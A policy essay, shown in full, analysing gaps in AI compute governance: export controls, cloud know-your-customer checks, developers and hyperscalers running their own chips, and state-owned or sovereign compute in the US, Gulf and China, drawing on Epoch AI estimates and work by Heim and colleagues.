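The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster notes that the remaining options depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Foundries, like exporters, are therefore mainly looking for foreign rivals. If an American company has its chips made in Taiwan and delivered to its data centre at home, the foundry's check will confirm that the customer is American. The presumption concerns the type of chip, so BIS learns nothing from it about the model the company will train.

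A Chinese company that designs its own chips and has them made in China avoids foreign foundries, so the United States can intervene only earlier in the supply chain. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and on more chipmaking equipment. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that BIS also claimed authority over more foreign-made products. Such measures may limit how many chips a rival can make, but US officials have no say in how the chips are used once they exist.

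### The defence bill

Congress may soon tighten the controls on China. In July 2026 its leaders moved to include three China-focused export measures in the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the most important of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, as a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern.

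House Republicans released the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reports in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) that the bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies based or registered in countries of concern. The bill would also limit shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to half the amount that suppliers ship to customers for use in the United States.

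The bill is not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Both provisions would tighten the existing test of nationality and destination. The cap on shipments to China is a share of American customers' purchases, so it would rise as they bought more chips. Neither provision would give officials a reason to look at how those customers use the chips.

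### Judging the controls by their aim

Defenders of the controls can reply that ignoring American owners is not a fault. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed the controls to keep advanced computing from foreign military rivals, and a US developer that buys chips in Texas is not one. BIS described the aim of the October 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips, or to make those "critical for military advantage". It said the November 2026 rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in other countries.

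That defence of the design is fair, and the headquarters test is a sensible way to pursue the aim because ownership is much easier to establish than future use. BIS's record is less impressive, because it took four years from the first AI chip controls to restrict large rentals, even though it had known since at least 2009 that customers could use computing power from abroad without an export taking place. It is too early to know whether data centres will identify Chinese customers correctly under the November rule, or whether those customers will stay just under 760 H100s at each provider.

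The defence does not show that export controls also guard against misuse by the owners themselves. Many of the company executives and heads of state whom Forethought worries about would pass the nationality test. The exclusion for US companies may also increase the compute that such owners hold. In Malaysia, a local firm now has to apply for a licence and wait, while an American competitor only has to make sure that someone files reports. US hyperscalers will therefore probably build some of the data centres that local firms would otherwise have built, and they can then rent out the capacity or use it for their own models.

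BIS could not easily close this gap by adding American companies to its list of suspects. It based the November rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Johnson notes, and a company that runs a model on its own chips in the United States is not exporting them. Requiring the company to disclose that use would need a different legal basis.

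## Developers and cloud companies that run AI on their own chips

A company that trains AI on its own chips in its own country may never deal with a licence officer or a cloud provider. Nobody publishes how much of the world's AI computing happens this way, but Epoch AI has estimated which companies own the chips and how much compute the leading developers use, and these figures can be combined into a rough estimate.

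### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an Nvidia H100. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total of 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these came from tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs itself. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to longform.social, which relays Epoch AI's estimates. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world total.

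These companies do not publish lists of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from financial data. It divides chipmakers' revenue by average prices to estimate how many chips they sold. It then splits Nvidia's sales among the largest buyers using Nvidia's own statements and analysts' estimates, and compares the result with each buyer's capital spending. For example, analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that had still been true in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's spending would have shrunk during a building boom, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13 per cent. It credits custom chips such as TPUs to the company that designed them. It repeats the calculation with many plausible inputs to get a range, which for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

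The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China and chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. They count a chip once its maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. They also give little detail on the owners of roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, many of which are smaller cloud companies. None of this is likely to change the ranking, since smuggling would have to supply millions of chips to bring China level with the hyperscalers. The exact percentage is less certain, because Epoch AI has revised its figures. It earlier estimated that the five companies' share had risen from about 60 per cent in early 2024 to about two-thirds, and it has since changed both numbers. As of late November 2026, its ownership series ended with 2025.

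### From ownership to use

The 71 per cent overstates how much compute escapes customer checks, because cloud companies rent out much of what they own. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes the compute that runs Gemini, Google's own model, for paying businesses, who get the model's answers but no control of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates the compute of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, from both halves:

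DeepMind's compute = Google's working compute × (cloud share × DeepMind's part of the cloud half + internal share × DeepMind's part of the internal half)

The central estimates give 3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57), or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The calculation starts from 3.42 million rather than 5 million because new chips take time to install. On the same estimates, outside cloud customers, whom Google could check, use about a third of Google's working compute. Google uses the other two-thirds itself, for DeepMind and for products such as search and advertising.

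Epoch AI has made similar estimates for four other developers. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has since become part of the rocket company SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
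| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| xAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | xAI |

DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and xAI together used about 3.2 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 million without the small amounts that Meta and xAI probably rented. That is half of what the five developers used and about a fifth of the 16 million running worldwide, by the reference estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The margins of error are wide, but a fifth is a more realistic measure of the gap for frontier AI than 71 per cent.

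OpenAI and Anthropic used the other half, and their cloud partners owned almost all of it. This limits the argument that customer checks miss the leading developers, because a government could have required those partners to check two of the three largest users. How useful such a check would be depends on the relationship between the developer and its cloud partner.

### When the developer runs its own data centre

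In a data centre that Google runs for DeepMind, only Google's employees and contractors can see which jobs are running. Outsiders can mostly see only the size of a site, through chip deliveries, power use or satellite images. For example, Epoch AI used a satellite-based model to estimate that Colossus 2, xAI's second large data centre near Memphis, still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. Epoch AI also notes that outside investors co-own some of xAI's data centres and will co-own Meta's planned Hyperion site, but investors do not usually run the computers in the buildings they finance. These outsiders would probably not notice misuse, and only the company's own managers could refuse to allow it.

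A developer can quickly move out of reach of know-your-customer rules by opening its own data centre. In 2024 xAI trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. That September it opened its own data centre, Colossus 1, with 100,000 chips. If the United States had then required cloud companies to check large domestic customers, Oracle would have had to file records on Grok 2, but nobody would have had to file any on what xAI trained in Colossus.

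Heim and colleagues refused to exempt internal use because they wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rules by using their own chips. Few developers would build a data centre just to avoid the rules, since identity checks cost almost nothing by comparison. The more serious problem is that developers tend to buy their own chips as they grow, so a rule limited to rentals would stop covering them just as their models became more powerful.

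### When the provider is also an investor

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and the first three also sell it compute. The investments and purchases are often agreed together. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a November 2025 deal in which Microsoft committed up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones.

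Amazon could notice heavy use of its data centres and cut off a customer. But cutting off Anthropic would cost Amazon rent and reduce the value of its investment, and might leave it with chips that few others want. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic that held about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these chips provided about 40 per cent of all the compute Anthropic used. Anthropic may have taken more than half of all existing Trainium2 capacity.

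Heim and colleagues base their collusion argument on ties like these. They want governments to use compute providers to check what developers report, for example by comparing the stated size of a training run with the provider's records. This works only if the provider will contradict its customer. When the developer and provider are the same firm or close partners, both gain financially from rapid progress in AI, so both have a reason to let a false report stand. Heim and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024, though its concern was competition.

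The paper proposes a whistleblower scheme in addition to outside scrutiny. It also suggests that providers might eventually need an operating licence, with rules to keep them sufficiently independent of their customers, and that antitrust law could limit the closest partnerships.

The argument rests on incentives, and the paper cites no case in which a provider and a developer filed a false report together. Large public companies also risk a great deal by lying to a government, so a provider is probably more likely to avoid asking awkward questions than to join in a fraud. A provider's incentives can also conflict. Google has a stake in Anthropic but competes with it through DeepMind, so it would not lose in every way if Anthropic had to stop a project. The argument is strongest when the provider and developer are the same firm, because that firm has no such competing interest.

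### When rivals rent to each other

In 2026 several developers began renting computing power from competitors. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October, and the start-up Reflection AI signed a smaller deal. Meta and OpenAI have each agreed to rent from Google.

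Such deals bring compute within reach of customer checks. Until May 2026 xAI used Colossus 1 itself, so there was no customer to check. SpaceX now has a customer, and because the two compete, SpaceX has little reason to cover up for it. But SpaceX also has a strong financial reason to keep the customer, because the three contracts together bring in about $2.3 billion a month. Competition also makes customers more secretive, and Anthropic has good commercial reasons to stop SpaceX from learning how it trains its models.

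A provider's power to refuse service depends partly on how quickly it can act. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites a CNBC report. At 40 per cent utilisation, Colossus 1 could perform 10^26 FLOP in ten to eleven days, so a customer could complete eight training runs of that size before the notice period ended. To stop a dangerous project sooner, a provider would need a separate contractual or legal right to suspend service immediately.

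### What a provider can see

Even an independent and determined provider can see only part of its customer's work. Heim and colleagues sort the information a provider has by how closely it reflects that work. Billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and are very hard for the customer to falsify. Cluster-wide readings cover power use and traffic between machines. Some providers also record how busy each chip and its memory are. The customer's code and data normally stay private.

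A provider can still infer a good deal about a job. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchange data in regular patterns but send little to the outside world. The six providers interviewed for the paper often already collected such readings to improve their services. In one set of experiments, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. However, the researchers had run most of those jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a false report to a regulator. A customer could also disguise a job, though this would probably slow it down.

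A provider cannot determine from these readings which model is running, who ordered the job or why. If a developer ran a thousand copies of a model to write software, the chips would behave in much the same way whether the copies worked for paying customers or for one executive, although the network traffic leaving the building might differ. A provider also sees only its own share of a developer's computing. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and CoreWeave, so none of them could calculate Anthropic's total use without the others' records.

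The provider's ways of stopping a customer are just as crude. It can easily suspend or restrict a whole account, but Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that it could not block a single model without looking at the customer's code or data. If Amazon suspected that someone at Anthropic was misusing one model, stopping that person might require interrupting the service for millions of innocent users.

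Cloud providers have more control when they sell access to a developer's model through their own service, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Anthropic's models. They run the model themselves, and the developer may be unable to redirect the chips to its own research. Epoch AI estimates that such services used only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

A company that owns its data centre could inspect everything, including the code, the data and the names of the employees who started each job. Google can see far more of DeepMind's work than any cloud provider can see of its customers' work, but Google is also the company being scrutinised.

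### Plans to own more

OpenAI and Anthropic may not always rent their compute. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, which designs them with Google. In April, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own 10 to 20 per cent of the year's TPU production. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company's filing for its stock-market listing also revealed plans for its own data centres.

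So far, though, Anthropic has mostly signed leases. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's total compute commitments at $895.4 billion.

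Even the TPUs may end up belonging to a separate company. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to raise about $36 billion for a company set up to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. As of June 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

Such a lease would give Anthropic a separate supplier on paper, but for customer checks it matters more who operates the chips than who owns them. A company set up to hold chips and repay lenders would have no reason to employ engineers to monitor how the tenant uses them. If Anthropic ran the machines itself, outsiders would know no more about their use than if it had bought them. The cloud rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would probably not apply, since it covered services in which the user does not control the hardware.

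OpenAI's plans are less clear. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is reportedly interested in owning compute, and it has ordered a custom chip from Broadcom. But the data centre developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own all or part of its best-known site, Stargate in Abilene, Texas. Oracle reportedly buys all the compute there, and Epoch AI knows of no ownership stake held by OpenAI.

These decisions will affect a growing share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the compute running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, a 20 per cent share would double in about two and a half years. By then, customer checks could cover most frontier AI if the two companies keep renting from cloud providers, but very little of it if they start running their own machines.

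### Known companies, unknown uses

Critics of customer checks can object that a KYC file on these companies would add nothing, because governments already know who they are. The objection is right about identity. Heim and colleagues themselves say that the scheme is for large corporations and that few customers use compute on this scale.

But officials can know that Google owns a data centre without knowing what it does there. Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's compute ranges from 1 million to more than 2.5 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that Meta's AI laboratory probably gets between a third and four-fifths of the company's working compute, but calls this estimate "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". The range for xAI is much narrower, largely because SpaceX disclosed its chips and power capacity when it prepared to sell shares. All three companies' identities were known, and the estimates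 differed in precision because of what each company had disclosed about its computing.

Financial disclosures, however, mostly give only totals. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, so no paying customer sees the results of most of this computing as it happens. But a cost breakdown does not identify the resulting models or the people who decided what to run. Suppliers' accounts give even less detail. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, notes that Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of larger totals.

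Without this information, serious misuse could go unnoticed. Suppose a senior executive at DeepMind secretly diverted 1 per cent of its compute, or about 15,800 H100-equivalents. That is about 20 times the rental that triggers the November 2026 export rule for a Chinese customer. At 40 per cent utilisation, the diverted compute could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six months, or run several hundred copies of a large model around the clock. Epoch AI could not detect a change of that size, because the range of its estimate for DeepMind is about a hundred times wider.

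Governments may know more than Epoch AI because they can question companies privately. But unless companies are legally required to answer, governments learn only what each company chooses to disclose. An ordinary KYC check would not uncover the diverted 1 per cent either, because the customer would be Google both before and after the diversion. To find it, someone outside the company would need regular figures on how Google uses its compute, detailed enough to show that 1 per cent was missing.

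## Governments that own or command their own compute

Sovereign compute is compute that a government owns, or that a company runs under its direction. A government can order Google to report how it uses its chips, but when a government runs the chips itself, it writes the rules, enforces them and is supposed to follow them. Outside scrutiny of this compute depends mostly on where the chips come from and who operates them.

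A government that imports its chips has to satisfy a foreign government when it buys them. A government whose own country's companies design or make the chips needs no export licence, so no foreign official examines the purchase. A private cloud company could in principle check a government customer that rents from it, but the company usually has to obey that same government.

### What makes compute sovereign

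*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, separates three levels of compute sovereignty: the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. A data centre in Paris that Microsoft owns and fills with Nvidia chips is French at the first level only. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) offers a more practical test, operational control, which a country has if it can observe its systems, make decisions about them and carry those decisions out without relying too much on outsiders. This test matters most for misuse, because whoever operates a cluster controls what runs on it.

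By this standard, many national projects are less sovereign than they look. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of their total investment value, which the paper uses as a stand-in for compute. For projects described as having AI uses, the American share of value was 56 per cent. Host-country companies operated only 11 per cent of the total value. These are rough estimates, because the researchers could not identify an operator for more than a third of the value and some governments, including China's, disclose little.

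Richardson and colleagues conclude that the United States could use American operators to enforce its rules abroad, and that building data centres at home does not guarantee independence. Customer checks also need a party inside the data centre that answers to somebody other than the host government, and a foreign operator fills that role. A country that replaces foreign operators with its own gains control but loses that outside party.

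### A Gulf company with American chips

The case of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, shows what a foreign seller's government can demand of a buyer. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. The company's investors include the Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala, Microsoft and the American firm Silver Lake, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

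In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). If each of these Blackwell chips does twice the work of an H100, 35,000 of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks at 40 per cent utilisation. That is enough for a serious training project, but only about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

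Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) suggests making these requirements public. G42 had already accepted other oversight in 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion and gained a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used its technology. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using its clusters in breach of US export rules. The system may still have been at an early stage in April, when the State Department described it as something G42 and its American partners were still "exploring", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

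G42 has therefore faced monitoring as well as a check at purchase. But the monitoring was designed to find unauthorised users, especially Chinese ones. If an Emirati ministry used the same chips to watch Emirati citizens, the system would probably record it as an authorised user.

Washington then gave up much of this leverage. On 10 July 2026, BIS changed the rules in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) to let all UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Their approval has no expiry date. State-owned companies do not qualify automatically. BIS approved G42 and its subsidiary Core42 by name, but only until 6 April 2027. After that, they must either have become American companies or apply again. The armed forces therefore face a lighter check than G42, although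 the general bans on certain end uses still apply to both.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that the earlier limits on remote access from China were licence conditions, so they no longer apply to chips that no longer need a licence. The November 2026 rule on renting to Chinese companies has probably restored part of that protection, but it did not restore American officials' ability to see what the UAE government runs for itself.

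G42 may come under closer American control. Its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies but have made no final decision, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web.

Much Gulf compute will serve foreign developers. G42 (2025) announced that it is building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster, for OpenAI. In Saudi Arabia, Humain plans another 84 megawatts of Nvidia capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A state-backed company could run ordinary customer checks on these developers. But the Saudi state owns Humain through its Public Investment Fund, and Just Security reports that some Saudi government services are using Humain's new chips. To run the same checks on those services, Humain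 would have to vet the state that owns it.

Outsiders may also find it harder to tell how much compute the UAE has. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that after Iran threatened the large campus planned near Abu Dhabi, the government decided to replace it with smaller, hardened sites across the country. The new layout is meant to protect the chips from missiles, but analysts who estimate capacity from satellite images will have to find more buildings and will be able to see less of what each one contains.

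### Chinese systems with Chinese chips

China's state-backed systems can avoid even the check at purchase. In April 2026, a scientific research cluster in Zhengzhou reached 60,000 AI processors, double its size two months earlier, without any American chips, Chik reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Sugon, which made the processors, is affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) places the cluster at the core of a national supercomputing network.

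In July a successor with 100,000 Chinese-made processors went live in the same city, according to the Italian trade agency's *Newsletter Information and Communication Technology (ICT)* (ITA Beijing Office, 2026). Wang and Ma (2026) describe Sugon's plans for the system in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, an article in the Chinese state-owned *Global Times*. Sugon intends it to serve universities, companies and individuals, and to train and run large models and perform scientific simulations. The reports don't give the processors' speed, so nobody can reliably convert the cluster's capacity into H100 equivalents.

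Such a conversion is possible for LineShine, a supercomputer at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. In June 2026 it became the fastest machine in TOP500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers, as Shenzhen Government Online (2026) announced. It runs on a Chinese processor, and TOP500 lists its power consumption as 42 megawatts and its peak speed as about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second. That figure is for 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for precise simulations. AI work uses shorter numbers, and on 16-bit numbers the machine is four times as fast:

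4 × 2.74 × 10^18 ≈ 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP per second

LineShine's peak speed equals that of about 11,000 H100s. Even at 40 per cent utilisation, which a machine built for simulation may not reach, it would need almost nine months to perform 10^26 FLOP. Although LineShine is state-owned and the top-ranked supercomputer, OpenAI used roughly 150 times as much compute at the end of 2025.

No foreign licensing authority had to approve how these systems are used, and none can set conditions on their use now. The United States is in a similar position when its agencies buy from Nvidia. Nvidia relies on Taiwanese and Dutch suppliers, but neither the Taiwanese nor the Dutch government examines what American agencies do with the chips.

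### China's share of the world's compute

Chinese companies held about 5 per cent of the world's tracked AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. Their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's compute, at least by the chips' rated speeds, so a growing part of that compute came from a supplier that the US government does not license.

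Epoch AI's estimate of China's compute leaves out smuggled chips. Researchers it cites put these at more than 100,000 for 2024, with wide uncertainty, which would be around a tenth of China's tracked total. The estimate also leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its Chinese category covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, so Sugon's processors in Zhengzhou and the LineShine machine appear to be missing. If each of the 100,000 newer Sugon processors matched an H100, which is doubtful, they would add half a percentage point to China's share.

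American exports could change the total more. Records released by a House committee in November 2026 show that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If China received all of them and each matched an H100, its tracked compute would nearly double. Its share of the world's compute might still not rise, because other countries are buying chips so quickly. All four Chinese companies the committee singled out are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged links to China's military, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

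None of these figures measures how much compute the Chinese government controls. Epoch AI stresses that its category covers companies based in China and does not mean government ownership. A state can also command compute it does not own. Richardson and colleagues point out that both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The US Defense Production Act also lets the president make companies put government orders first, which could probably include orders for computing time.

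### A government as a cloud customer

In December 2022 the US Defense Department gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle places on a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in total. The contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, covers work up to top-secret level. The companies own the data centres and choose the chips, and the department orders the services it needs. The department does not publish how much of this capacity is for AI.

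When the Pentagon rents compute from Amazon, there is at least a contract between a provider and a customer. Amazon can see that the Pentagon is using its machines, and it could refuse a job that broke its terms. But the Pentagon is a very large customer, and the US government also regulates Amazon, decides on its export licences and can sue it. Security rules may also prevent Amazon's compliance staff from learning what a classified job is for.

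Providers do sometimes refuse services to a state. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's content, and had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

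The case shows that a provider can act on little information. However, Microsoft acted after journalists had reported the misuse, and Israel is a foreign customer with limited power over an American company. Refusing the Pentagon would be much riskier for Microsoft, and a Chinese cloud company would find it even harder to refuse the Chinese army.

Renting compute from a foreign company gives a government a provider that is more independent of it, but exposes the government to another state's legal powers. *Sovereign Compute* recounts that in June 2025 Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that it could not guarantee that US authorities would not obtain data stored in France. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can compel US companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

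According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets out four tiers of sovereignty. Standards for European ownership and location get stricter as the work becomes more sensitive, largely to keep providers from outside the EU away from the most sensitive work. The standards test the supplier but not whether the public body renting the compute uses it properly, and they steer the most sensitive government work towards companies under European governments' own authority.

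### When the screener is also the user

If Egan and Heim's proposed scheme were law and an American intelligence agency rented 40,000 H100s for three months, the provider would easily identify the customer. It would then ask what the compute was for, and the agency could answer that the purpose was classified. Next, the provider would compare the agency with a high-risk profile that the government had written to identify foreign adversaries and criminals. Even if the provider reported the agency, the report would go to the Commerce Department, and the president can dismiss both its secretary and the agency's director at will. The cloud rule that the department proposed in 2024 would not require the provider to verify this customer, because the agency is not foreign.

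The same difficulty arises wherever the state both runs and polices compute. China's industry ministry announced in September 2026 that it could now monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Beijing may learn a good deal about private companies' clusters this way, but the monitoring gives nobody outside the state a view of the state's own clusters.

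One reply is that a government is made up of many people, and its departments often disagree. The Gulf exports support this. Just Security describes how concern in several parts of the US government slowed shipments to the UAE for months after President Trump announced the deals, and the Commerce Department attached conditions when it approved some. But the rule of July 2026 ended that process for approved buyers. A former Commerce official said there would no longer be room for debate inside the administration (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). BIS issued the rule without inviting public comment, as US export law allows.

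Disagreement between departments can expose mistakes and slow a doubtful project. It protects much less against misuse directed by the head of government, who can overrule or replace the officials who object.

### How AI law leaves out national security

AI laws could impose duties directly on government users, whoever owned the chips. But the most important of these laws, the EU AI Act, excludes in Article 2 AI systems that anyone places on the market, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of the type of organisation, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army.

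The EU made this exclusion because its treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble adds that international law is a better framework for military AI. The Act still applies when an agency uses a system built for defence in ordinary policing or for a civilian purpose. Constitutional rights and national surveillance laws apply in every case.

Even so, the exclusion depends heavily on the word "exclusively", and the ministry or agency will usually be the first to decide whether its system qualifies. A regulator could challenge that decision only if it knew about the system. A security service that trained a model on its own cluster, for its own analysts, would have no customers or suppliers who might tell the regulator about it.

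Other AI rules have similar gaps for national security. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect their national security. In the United States, a 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI publicly, but excluded AI in defence and national security systems.

### What remains at home

Legislatures can check government AI clusters because the clusters are expensive and legislatures control spending. They can also question officials and publish what they learn. Details of G42's monitoring system came out at a congressional hearing, and a House committee released the licences for China. In both cases, though, Congress was looking at what foreigners might do with American chips. The US government publishes little more than total budgets for its own intelligence agencies, and only some members of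 Congress see the details. Most legislators may therefore not notice a data centre funded through a secret budget line.

Secrecy also limits auditors. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's AI work in 2022, the department's first inventory listed 685 projects but left out classified ones. Auditors with security clearances can look further but may not be able to tell the public what they find.

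Courts need somebody to bring a case, and a person who does not know about a secret programme cannot easily show that it has caused harm. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications. A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed a separate programme in which the agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk. A special court had been approving it in secret since 2006. In 2015 a federal appeals court, which heard from the programme's opponents as well as the government, ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

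When an agency buys chips or cloud services, procurement rules normally require it to write a specification and sign a contract. These documents can show how much capacity the agency bought, but they show little about how the agency later uses it, and agencies can keep them secret if the work is classified.

Secrecy therefore weakens all of these checks, and the phone-records case suggests that they may work only after an employee or contractor speaks out. If AI systems took over more of the agency's work, fewer people would be able to do so. Countries without independent courts or a strong legislature have fewer of these checks to begin with.

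### The case for sovereign compute

Advocates of sovereign compute mostly worry about a different danger, dependence on other countries. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes governments' fear that relying on foreign providers for critical AI infrastructure harms the national interest. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* argues that export controls, sanctions and the dominance of a few platforms have shown how outsiders can restrict a country's access to compute. G42, for example, can buy chips without a licence only until a date set by Washington. A hospital system or tax office that relies on a foreign cloud could similarly lose service because of a dispute it has no part in.

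The advocates also want public control over private companies. One argument for sovereign AI, according to the Atlantic Council, is that without global rules, countries must hold AI companies accountable through their physical presence. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who mapped where cloud companies keep their AI chips, expect states that host compute to be better able to impose their rules on AI. Publicly owned compute could also let universities and small companies do work that only hyperscalers can now afford.

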